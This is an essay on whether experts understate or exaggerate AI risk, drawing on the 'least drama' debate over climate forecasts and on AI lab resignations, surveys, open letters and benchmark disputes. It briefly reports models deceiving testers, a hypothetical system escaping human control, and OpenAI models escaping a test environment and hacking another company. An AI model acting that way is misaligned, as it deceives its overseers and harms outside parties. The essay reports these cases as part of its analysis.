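# Do expert assessments of AI risk understate the danger or exaggerate it?

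## What did the "least drama" argument say about climate scientists?

Governments, companies and the public rely on experts to judge how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will become and how much harm it could do, from fraud and cyberattacks to help with biological weapons and even human extinction. Experts differ enormously on the gravest of these judgments, and events have not settled them, so people on both sides have come to suspect the experts of bias. ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from an American think tank on technology policy, makes the charge of exaggeration in its title. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), a researcher with ten years in AI made the opposite charge, writing that colleagues' lack of worry about extinction had mainly cultural and historical causes. Several rounds of inflated promises had come to nothing, the researcher argued, and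 by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence.

Climate science went through the same dispute earlier. ITIF considers climate change a closer analogy to AI than viruses or bombs because AI, like fossil fuel, is widely used and brings many benefits. The comparison is also useful for judging expert bias, because climate science has decades of forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and anyone can check them against the measurements.

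Sceptics of man-made global warming had long accused climate scientists of alarmism, often alleging that they wanted attention and grants. In 2013 Brysse, Oreskes and two colleagues replied in *Climate change prediction* that if the scientists leaned at all, they leaned towards caution. The four co-authors called this "erring on the side of least drama". Three of them study science and its institutions, and the fourth, Michael Oppenheimer, is a geoscientist. They pointed to a record of forecasts that came out too low and offered a theory of why scientists would produce such a record.

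Least-drama bias is the tendency of experts to prefer the less alarming of the conclusions their evidence allows. Understatement means giving a capability, effect or risk a lower value than the evidence warrants or the outcome shows. Experts can understate a danger without this bias because they lack information, and much of the dispute over the 2013 paper is about that possibility. In the AI debate, the opposite of understatement is hype, which means overstating either what AI can do or how dangerous it is.

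### The record of errors

Brysse and colleagues relied on comparisons of forecasts with outcomes that other scientists had already made. Most of the forecasts came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. The clearest error was in sea level. In 2001 the panel projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but in 2007 Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the sea had risen by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. The signed error (the forecast minus the outcome) was therefore minus 1.3 millimetres a year or worse. In 2009 the *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a review by an international group of climate scientists, reported a similar rise of 3.4 millimetres a year over fifteen years, about 80 per cent above the panel's past projections. It also reported that Arctic summer sea ice was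 shrinking much faster than in any of the models the panel had assessed for its 2007 report.

Other forecasts did better. Global temperature rose by 0.33°C in the sixteen years after 1990, which is in the upper part of the range the panel gave in 2001. The panel's statements about future hurricanes were, if anything, slightly more forceful than those of ten specialists who reviewed the question in 2010. Brysse and colleagues therefore describe a mixture of accurate forecasts and low ones, which leans low overall because very few forecasts were too high. They also point out that no IPCC projection up to that time had included the greenhouse gases that thawing Arctic soil could release, which would speed up the warming. That frozen soil holds about 1,672 gigatonnes of carbon, more than twice the amount in the atmosphere.

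### Why the errors would lean one way

A consistent bias towards low estimates needs a cause that pushes estimates down more than up. The climate modeller James Hansen had already blamed "scientific reticence", a wish to avoid saying anything that might prove slightly wrong, but Brysse and colleagues point out that fear of error ought to discourage low forecasts as much as high ones. The Australian economist Ross Garnaut had suggested that scientists dislike straying far from the average of their colleagues, but that would pull both high and low estimates towards the middle.

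The "least drama" argument is that scientists especially fear predicting a disaster that doesn't happen. Science values restraint, dispassion and scepticism. A forecast of disaster stirs emotion, and colleagues tend to find it unscientific for that reason alone, so scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. The statistical convention of requiring 95 per cent confidence creates a similar bias, because it makes it hard to claim an effect that doesn't exist but means researchers will miss some real ones.

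The paper's story about the ozone layer shows how scientists can be attacked when an alarming forecast doesn't come true. In January 1992 NASA scientists found greatly elevated levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, a sign that severe ozone loss could follow when sunlight returned. In February they warned the press that a hole like the Antarctic one might open that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than they expected, so the cloud particles that host the ozone-destroying reactions did not form, and no hole opened. An editorial in the *Washington Times* accused NASA of raising a false alarm for ideological ends, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter called the affair a blow to the agency's credibility, and a scientist at another federal agency hinted at "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story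 to tell". In the winter of 2010–11 a hole comparable to some of the Antarctic ones did open over the Arctic.

The NASA warning was too alarming, so it cannot count towards the record of low forecasts, but it bears on why forecasts were low. The scientists had the chemistry right but the weather wrong, and they were heavily attacked for the error. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack from environmentalists on scientists who had been too mild. Between 2008 and 2011 Brysse and O'Reilly also interviewed ozone and ice-sheet researchers. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that for many of the IPCC's climate scenarios scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because it compares what scientists believed with what they published. It is one man's impression,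 though the ozone chemist Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, agreed that each report had given the extreme possibilities too little weight.

Brysse and colleagues think politics alone cannot explain the caution, because the panel draws its members from many countries and the attacks came mostly in the United States. They also look at a dispute in which no industry had a stake. When some scientists proposed in the 1980s that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, many geologists resisted, partly because the idea was so dramatic. The palaeontologist Dale Russell remarked that colleagues favoured whichever hypothesis satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". The example is suggestive, but it is a single case in which the dramatic theory later gained wide acceptance. A fair test would also count the dramatic theories that geologists resisted and that turned out to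 be false.

In the argument, outside pressure matters because it reinforces scientists' own instinct to avoid dramatic claims. Many scientists have stood up to hostile newspapers, but that pressure is harder to resist when their training has also taught them to hold back.

The remaining cause is consensus drafting, and the main example is the IPCC's 2007 report. In the preceding decade, observers had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than in the models. Its disintegration could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries to millennia. The IPCC included what it could calculate reasonably well, which was the expansion of warming water and the melting of mountain glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces, and added a small term that held the flow of the ice sheets roughly constant for the century. It did not try to forecast rapid changes in that flow. Its range was 0.18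 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat. It could instead have used the models with warnings attached, set out several rough estimates side by side, or presented its figure as a probable lower bound. Individual scientists soon afterwards published estimates as high as two metres.

Several IPCC authors said in interviews that this was the best judgment possible at the time, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge in their 2013 paper that this may be true. A large group that must agree on a text tends to drop outlying views in any case. Brysse and colleagues add that it drops the dramatic ones first, and they suspect that the bias is stronger in groups than in scientists working alone.

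Another explanation does not depend on anyone disliking drama. If assessors leave out whatever they cannot calculate, and the missing item is far more likely to raise the total than to reduce it, the total will come out low. Accelerating ice flow and thawing soil are both items of this kind. A defender of the least-drama argument can answer that the choice of rule itself shows the preference, since the authors considered calling the result a lower bound but did not. The 2007 case alone is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

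### Objections and later measurements

Brysse and colleagues concede that they had only a few retrospective studies, and that several explanations might fit any one of them. They note that the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* drew on much the same data as Rahmstorf's comparison. Ice loss also accounts for a good part of the sea-level error, so a series of reports that underestimated ice loss looks more like one repeated mistake than several separate signs of a bias toward understatement.

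The first IPCC report, of 1990, doesn't fit the theory well, because it projected more warming than followed and its median forecast of sea level rise was too high. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge this and base their claim on the three later reports. But they trace the bias to values that scientists have held since the nineteenth century, which presumably influenced the 1990 report too. Perhaps the public attacks of the 1990s made scientists more cautious. Harris thought that the vilification of the IPCC author Ben Santer after the 1995 report had this effect on others, though this explanation gives politics a larger role than the paper does. The overestimate also has ordinary causes. According to Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, people emitted somewhat less greenhouse gas than the 1990 scenario assumed,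 and one of its reviewers believes the early models left out aerosols, which cool the climate.

Those reviewers were climate scientists responding to a 2019 newspaper article, which claimed more crudely than the 2013 paper that scientists had got climate change badly wrong. Alexis Berg of Harvard replied that the world had warmed essentially as projected. Amber Kerr of the University of California, Davis, accused the writer of selecting forecasts that were too low. She noted that in 1979 Hansen and others had estimated about 3°C of warming by 2035, which now looks like a large overestimate. Yet Berg agreed that polar ice was melting faster than scientists had first predicted. His summary of the record is close to that of Brysse and colleagues, but they disagree about the reason for the errors. Berg and the geologist Lauren Simkins attributed the ice errors to ignorance, since nobody had satellite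 observations of the whole Antarctic continent before the 1990s.

Ignorance is a good explanation, but scientists had at least heard of the danger. The glaciologist Peter Neff recalled in the same review that John Mercer had warned of disaster from the West Antarctic ice in *Nature* in 1978. The panel openly described that ice sheet as a special concern in its 1990 summary, but judged a major outflow unlikely within a century. That judgment rested on thin evidence and was on the calmer side, and either a bias or an honest best guess would have produced it.

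Longer records have since complicated the sea-level case. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared the panel's 1996 report with three decades of satellite data. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the panel had projected a most likely rise of almost 8 centimetres over thirty years, and that the actual rise was about 9. This small underestimate does not contradict Rahmstorf's finding, which concerned the 2001 report and covered only thirteen years, but it makes the most quoted number in the least-drama argument look less typical.

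However, the panel underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. The whole forecast fell short by only about one, so the other components together must have been roughly a centimetre too high. The errors partly cancelled, but the underestimate was in the component that could turn catastrophic. The 1996 forecast was therefore excellent for a planner who wants to know the average rate of rise, but less good for one who wants to know how bad things could get.

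The evidence that scientists were cautious is stronger for their estimates of how bad things could get, though it is a weaker kind of evidence. Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, compared 74 studies published since 1983 with the IPCC reports. The top of the IPCC's range for sea-level rise fell from 1.1 metres in 1990 to 0.94, then 0.88, then 0.59 in 2007. It rose to 0.82 in 2013, when that year's report included faster changes in the ice sheets. Part of this movement comes from changing definitions, because the early reports gave extreme ranges and the 2013 report gave a "likely" one. For high-emission scenarios, most of the upper estimates in individual studies were higher than the IPCC's.

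Garner and colleagues conclude that the panel did err on the side of least drama, but they also list causes unrelated to temperament. The panel favoured models that may respond too little to warming ice, and it reported a narrower band of outcomes. A range with at least 66 per cent probability can leave up to 17 per cent of the possibilities above its top, unmentioned. Garner and colleagues also compared forecasts only with other forecasts, so their finding that the panel was milder than its sources does not establish that the sources were right about 2100.

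Evidence from wording has the same limit. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted the terms of confidence and likelihood in an IPCC report. Average confidence was medium, and the categories of highest and lowest certainty always made up less than 8 per cent of the statements, according to ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019). That language is cautious, but whether it is too cautious depends on how often the statements prove true.

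ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), a campaign group's summary of an April 2026 paper, reports that ice-sheet models still cannot adequately capture some processes and that projections may therefore be too low.

Climate advocates and some researchers are still accused of exaggeration. An essay in the magazine Asterisk criticizes them for treating as "business as usual" a scenario in which coal use per person rises sixfold by 2100, and for advertising enormous changes in the odds of a heat wave that warming had made about one degree hotter. It names Oreskes among the campaigners. But it presents the IPCC as sober, citing the panel's latest assessment, which found no major global shift in hurricanes, droughts, floods or wildfires. A field can contain both a cautious panel and excitable advocates, so a finding about one group of experts can't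 be assumed to hold for another.

### The question for AI

Brysse and colleagues asked about the rate of sea-level rise and other quantities that instruments can measure. "AI risk" covers at least three kinds of prediction, and an expert can understate the danger in one and exaggerate it in another.

A capability forecast predicts how an AI system will score on a defined test, or when it will reach a given score. Like temperature forecasts, these can be checked quickly and clearly. An effect forecast predicts what AI will change in practice, for example how many untrained people will manage to complete a laboratory procedure with its help. Effect forecasts often concern uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from having an AI system rather than only the internet. High scores do not guarantee high uplift, because a system might answer biology exam questions better than most biologists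 and still add little for a beginner who cannot keep a cell culture alive. Someone who expected slow progress on the exam and rapid progress in the laboratory would then have understated the capability and overstated the effect. If both forecasts were combined into one view of "AI progress", the two errors could offset each other and look like good judgment, much as the errors of 1996 did in the total for sea level.

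A catastrophe estimate is the probability someone gives to mass death, extinction or permanent loss of human control. Here, "the concerned" are people who give AI catastrophe a substantial probability, and "the sceptics" are people who give it a very low one. No one can compute a signed error for these estimates. If a person puts the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and humanity survives, the estimate may still have been sound. Measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, takes many events, and extinction can happen at most once. Brysse and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with the West Antarctic ice sheet. Because the outcome lay far in the future, they had to argue from what the IPCC authors left out.

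One option is to check how the same people did on questions that have resolved, or to compare specialists with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Either way, the inference is weak, because a researcher may have expected test scores to rise slowly for reasons unrelated to whether people could keep control of a very capable system.

According to the 2013 paper, climate scientists' own habits and attacks from outside both pushed them toward milder forecasts. An AI company may profit from claims that its product is immensely powerful, even while its scientists hesitate to sound dramatic. Many of the people who speak about AI's risks work for such companies. In AI, scientific caution and commercial interest may therefore push in opposite directions, and their net effect could differ between a forecast of test scores and an estimate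 of the risk of catastrophe.

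## What would make AI experts understate risk?

Researchers can understate a danger because they underestimate it or because they say less than they believe. Ridicule and academic habit can lead them to underestimate it, because people seldom study a possibility that their colleagues find silly. Salaries and contracts mainly restrict what they say. If AI experts say less than they believe, their private remarks should be more alarming than their public ones, and they should speak more frankly after leaving a job. Neither comparison would reveal a bias in their beliefs.

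### Ridicule, peer review, pay and contracts

Most people first met the idea of machines destroying humanity in films, so a scientist who raises it risks sounding as if they have confused science with fiction. Even people who accept the danger can seem embarrassed by the vocabulary. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, yet he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "the word doom is kind of silly".

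Academic publishing also favors what researchers can measure. A researcher who finds that a model deceives its testers in a certain share of trials can show reviewers a method and a number. If the same researcher argues that a far more capable successor would escape human control, reviewers may ask for evidence that cannot exist until someone builds such a system. Over time, journals would fill with modest, measurable faults, and the gravest possibility would be discussed mainly in blogs and popular books. Anyone who judged the danger by the academic literature would then underestimate it, much as the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range came out low because it omitted ice flow that scientists could not calculate. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, not on any count of rejected papers.

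Some senior academics find the subject distasteful. AI Impacts, a group that polls AI researchers, invited about 20,000 of them to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined, complaining that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. His objection may have been purely methodological, since asking about extinction suggests that it is a real possibility. If sceptics refuse to answer, respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole, so academic disdain can also raise a published estimate.

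Industry jobs discourage people from speaking about risk even when no manager asks for silence. An employee who declares that the company's product could kill everyone can expect trouble with lawyers, investors and colleagues. Shares give employees another reason to keep quiet. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic staff must stay six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and that he left after four. An employee with years of vested or promised shares has much more to lose. University researchers who depend on the companies for grants, computing power or their students' future jobs would have a similar but weaker motive.

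Contracts can silence experts who would otherwise speak out about risk. A confidentiality agreement forbids employees to disclose internal facts, such as a failed safety test, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even if they rely only on public facts. Confidentiality can also lead outside experts to understate the danger in good faith, because they must form their estimates without the hidden evidence. In June 2024, former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alleged in an open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). The letter presents one side of a dispute and does not establish how common retaliation is, but fear of retaliation can keep people quiet even where it is rare.

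### Soares's essay and the replies

People who want to influence governments also have reason to hold back because they think a milder message will work better. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction from AI for many years, attacks this habit in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he feared superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would wipe out humanity, and that he thought the process could start within three years.

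Soares objects mainly to people substituting one worry for another. Someone deeply worried about superintelligence talks to a legislator about terrorists and bioweapons instead, because that subject seems more respectable. Soares thinks listeners notice the insincerity, and that the speaker confirms the impression that the real worry is shameful. Substitution would also distort the public record by making experts look less worried about loss of human control than they are, and perhaps more worried about bioweapons.

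Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened human extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. They didn't follow this advice, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that an even milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to burden an ordinary young industry, because people who expected everyone to die would have asked for more than annual reports. He concedes that the episode is consistent with both conclusions.

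Soares offers as new evidence the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is a striking response to a book with that title, but Soares was also asking readers to preorder it. He reports less flattering results too. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. Members of Congress were evidently more sympathetic in private than in public, but they are not the experts whose bias is in question.

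Several people who share much of Soares's concern disagreed with him in the replies. One thought that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and that a stronger version would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. This critic also thought views in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable, not because anyone had spoken bluntly. Soares answered that staffers had received him well as early as the summer of 2023.

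Another commenter, writing from the perspective of someone who puts the danger at about 25 per cent, said that such a person could not honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly managed halt might make things much worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists campaigning confidently against the Shah without knowing what would replace him. On this view, mild language may accurately reflect an uncertain belief, so observers cannot assume that the speaker is hiding something. But when someone in the thread complained that many worried people wish AI development would stop while telling outsiders that stopping is naive, a participant agreed that this was an easy error and admitted to having sometimes made it. Even a commenter who doubted Soares's explanation for the hedging guessed that people hedge mainly because they fear their position is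 unpalatable.

### What people said when they left

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, resigned from Google in the spring of 2023. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on the company, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* quotes him as saying that he could not speak this way while Google paid him. Even an eminent scientist who praised his employer felt unable to talk freely while working there, and less secure colleagues presumably feel more constrained.

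Hinton's change of tone had a second cause, however. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had until then expected general AI to be decades away and was shortening that estimate. Part of the difference between what he said at Google and what he said afterwards therefore came from a new belief, and we cannot tell from his resignation how much came from leaving the company.

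Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, comes closer to directly comparing what AI developers say in public with what they say in private. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote in his resignation post, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. TechSpot reports that, by his account, senior employees were more worried than their junior colleagues. If so, the gap between public and private statements would be widest among the people journalists quote most often. He later told WIRED that colleagues at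 Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He described the risk from present models as low, but feared the systems that would arise when AI began to improve itself. Lichtenberg reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

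Coxon's account is useful because he compared what the same people said in private and in public, as the ozone scientist Jonathan Shanklin did for the IPCC. He also gave up money to leave, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. But he named none of the executives, gave no figures for what they believe, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. He wrote in his post that neither company was acting responsibly, then told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and was worried about what the race would make it do. Hubinger's reply confirms that serious people at Anthropic hold the belief, but not that executives tone it down for the press.

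### Do private estimates exceed public ones?

Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secret about what the industry's leaders believe, according to Gizmodo. The published estimates are consistent with this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several alongside Hubinger's. Hinton had given a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase covers more than extinction, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that leaders publish small probabilities and keep large ones private.

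In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the reporters say they ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a deadly engineered pathogen. They describe the leaders' public statements as more careful versions of the same thing. The gap cannot be very wide, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI divisions of Microsoft and Meta had signed a public letter about AI-derived bioweapons the month before. The private answers also fit poorly with Soares's theory that people cite bioweapons as a more respectable worry in place of superintelligence, since these leaders should then have dropped the substitute in private. Perhaps they were still being more careful with reporters than they would be with colleagues.

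Longer interviews give higher estimates of the risk but have a different weakness. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, recorded 22 interviews with current and former employees of the leading companies and published twelve. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which he considered absurdly high. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Smartmania's Czech report on the series, Palisade acknowledges that its sample is unrepresentative. It recruited through its own contacts, safety staff are over-represented, and most of those who agreed had something to say. They also spoke on camera, so the interviews cannot show what people say only in private.

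Survey respondents don't have to defend a number under their own names, so they may have less reason to understate risk. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median estimate for extinction or permanent severe disempowerment was 10 per cent, no higher than the figures Hinton and Hubinger gave openly. But the most worried people are also the most likely to volunteer a figure in public, so comparing them with an average researcher gives little evidence either way about whether anyone is holding back. A proper test would be to ask the same people the same question twice, once anonymously and once for publication.

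The testimony of Coxon, Hinton and the participants in Soares's thread is reasonably good evidence that some experts soften their language or avoid the subject. The evidence that they privately assign higher probabilities to the danger than they publish is much weaker and comes mostly from one man's recollection of unnamed colleagues.

### Has the stigma weakened?

If shame and fear for their careers had led experts to understate risk, that bias should have shrunk as alarm became more respectable, as it had among some senior people in AI by 2026. That July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace.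 The number of signatures later passed 1,300, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently without better safeguards, and that most people could then die. Axios reports that he was joining OpenAI's board and safety committee that same week, so voicing this fear did not disqualify him from a senior post, at least at OpenAI.

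The letter is weaker evidence that AI company employees now feel free to speak about risk than the number of signatures suggests. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, so junior staff who signed at those companies were agreeing with their bosses. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter's aim, while Meta declined to comment. The letter also never mentions extinction. In a personal comment beside his signature, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that humanity must slow down to survive, but other signatories did not have to endorse those words. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the drafters for leaving out the full scope of the threat, because this let people with different views of the risk sign.

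This is the kind of consensus drafting that Brysse and colleagues described in the IPCC. A reader who relied on the text to judge what its most worried signatories believe would underestimate how much danger they see. But the drafters had a good reason to leave out Gao's view, since many signatories may not have shared it, and including it would have overstated what they believed.

Public candour has not grown steadily either. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023 and urged the Senate to license advanced AI. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, he said that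 the pace of development might have to slow. A person can oppose licensing and still fear extinction, so the reversal doesn't prove that he hid a belief. But a gradual loss of stigma would not explain why he sounded more relaxed in 2025 than in 2023. Political and commercial circumstances probably mattered more.

Experts' beliefs were changing as well. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano had long expected AI to advance relatively gradually and people to make it safe, but he now saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hubinger wrote that AI was coming to improve itself faster than Anthropic had thought. Louder warnings could therefore mean that experts have become more candid, more frightened, or both, and only greater candour would narrow the gap between what they believe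 and what they say.

Audience size is also a poor measure of how much experts had been holding back. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to the public having turned against data centres in the meantime, and to the fact that repetition can make a belief seem more plausible. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Soares had quoted warning that regulation would put America behind China, now called the risk "scary as hell". Listeners had become more receptive, which made it easier for experts to speak out.

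People who warn about AI are also still ridiculed. Gizmodo labelled Coxon an "AI doomlord", and many people took Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. The suspicion of marketing is awkward for company researchers, who now risk sounding like salesmen instead of cranks. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

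In October 2026, after this publicity, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. This is compatible with the July letter, because it may be easier to sign a warning about future superintelligence that the chief executive has also signed than to tell one's own team that the next product isn't ready.

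## Who gains from exaggerating AI's power or its dangers?

Critics of the AI industry often accuse companies of exaggerating both what their systems can do and how dangerous they are. They argue that talk of danger helps companies because a product that could end the world must be impressively powerful. Outsiders can often check a claim about ability by repeating a test or asking specialists, but they have no outcome to compare with an estimate of catastrophe, so critics who think the danger is exaggerated tend to argue from motive instead. Evidence that a company inflated a test score does not show that it also exaggerates the danger.

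AI companies have a clear financial motive to overstate what their systems can do. Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to go public, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A company with such large losses needs investors to believe it will grow much larger. Hendrix (2026), introducing a discussion among scholars of hype, argues that trillions of dollars of investment both require hype and cause it to compound.

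### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the strength of the score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

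ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in this harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. With these features, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and cost less to run. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none".

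Both numbers are genuine, and OpenAI has a reasonable case for the higher one. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup made its models look worse than they were. A person playing these games doesn't have to forget their reasoning between moves, and any developer who pays for Astra can switch the features on. But ARC Prize wants to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

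The most widely shared comparison overstated Astra's gain over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. In the same harness, the gain was about 55 percentage points, not 92. The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had used the mismatched scores. The result was not all hype, however, since the like-for-like improvement was still eightfold. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but denied that it had shown AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often doesn't.

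OpenAI also changed other launch figures. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found five altered numbers. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back. The mathematics score of a rival Anthropic model dropped from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then settled at 83. Some edits helped Anthropic, though The Next Web judged that most favoured Astra. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered the innocent explanation that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. The edits fit either explanation. The system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and risks, would be the place to settle the question, but Reuel and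 Hardy found that OpenAI's did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

### The disputed enzyme

Three weeks after the Astra launch, Anthropic announced a biological discovery by its model Claude. Its scientists had used 950 AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) to search genetic databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. After 21 hours, one agent had found that some viruses that infect bacteria carry a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for such an enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the find, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that chief executive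 Dario Amodei wrote that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism, and that shares in gene-editing companies fell.

Nobody yet knows what the system does, as Anthropic itself acknowledged. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told reporters that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. In a widely shared post endorsed by the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in learning its function. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) takes this account from MIT Technology Review, which concluded that the agents had helped with grunt work.

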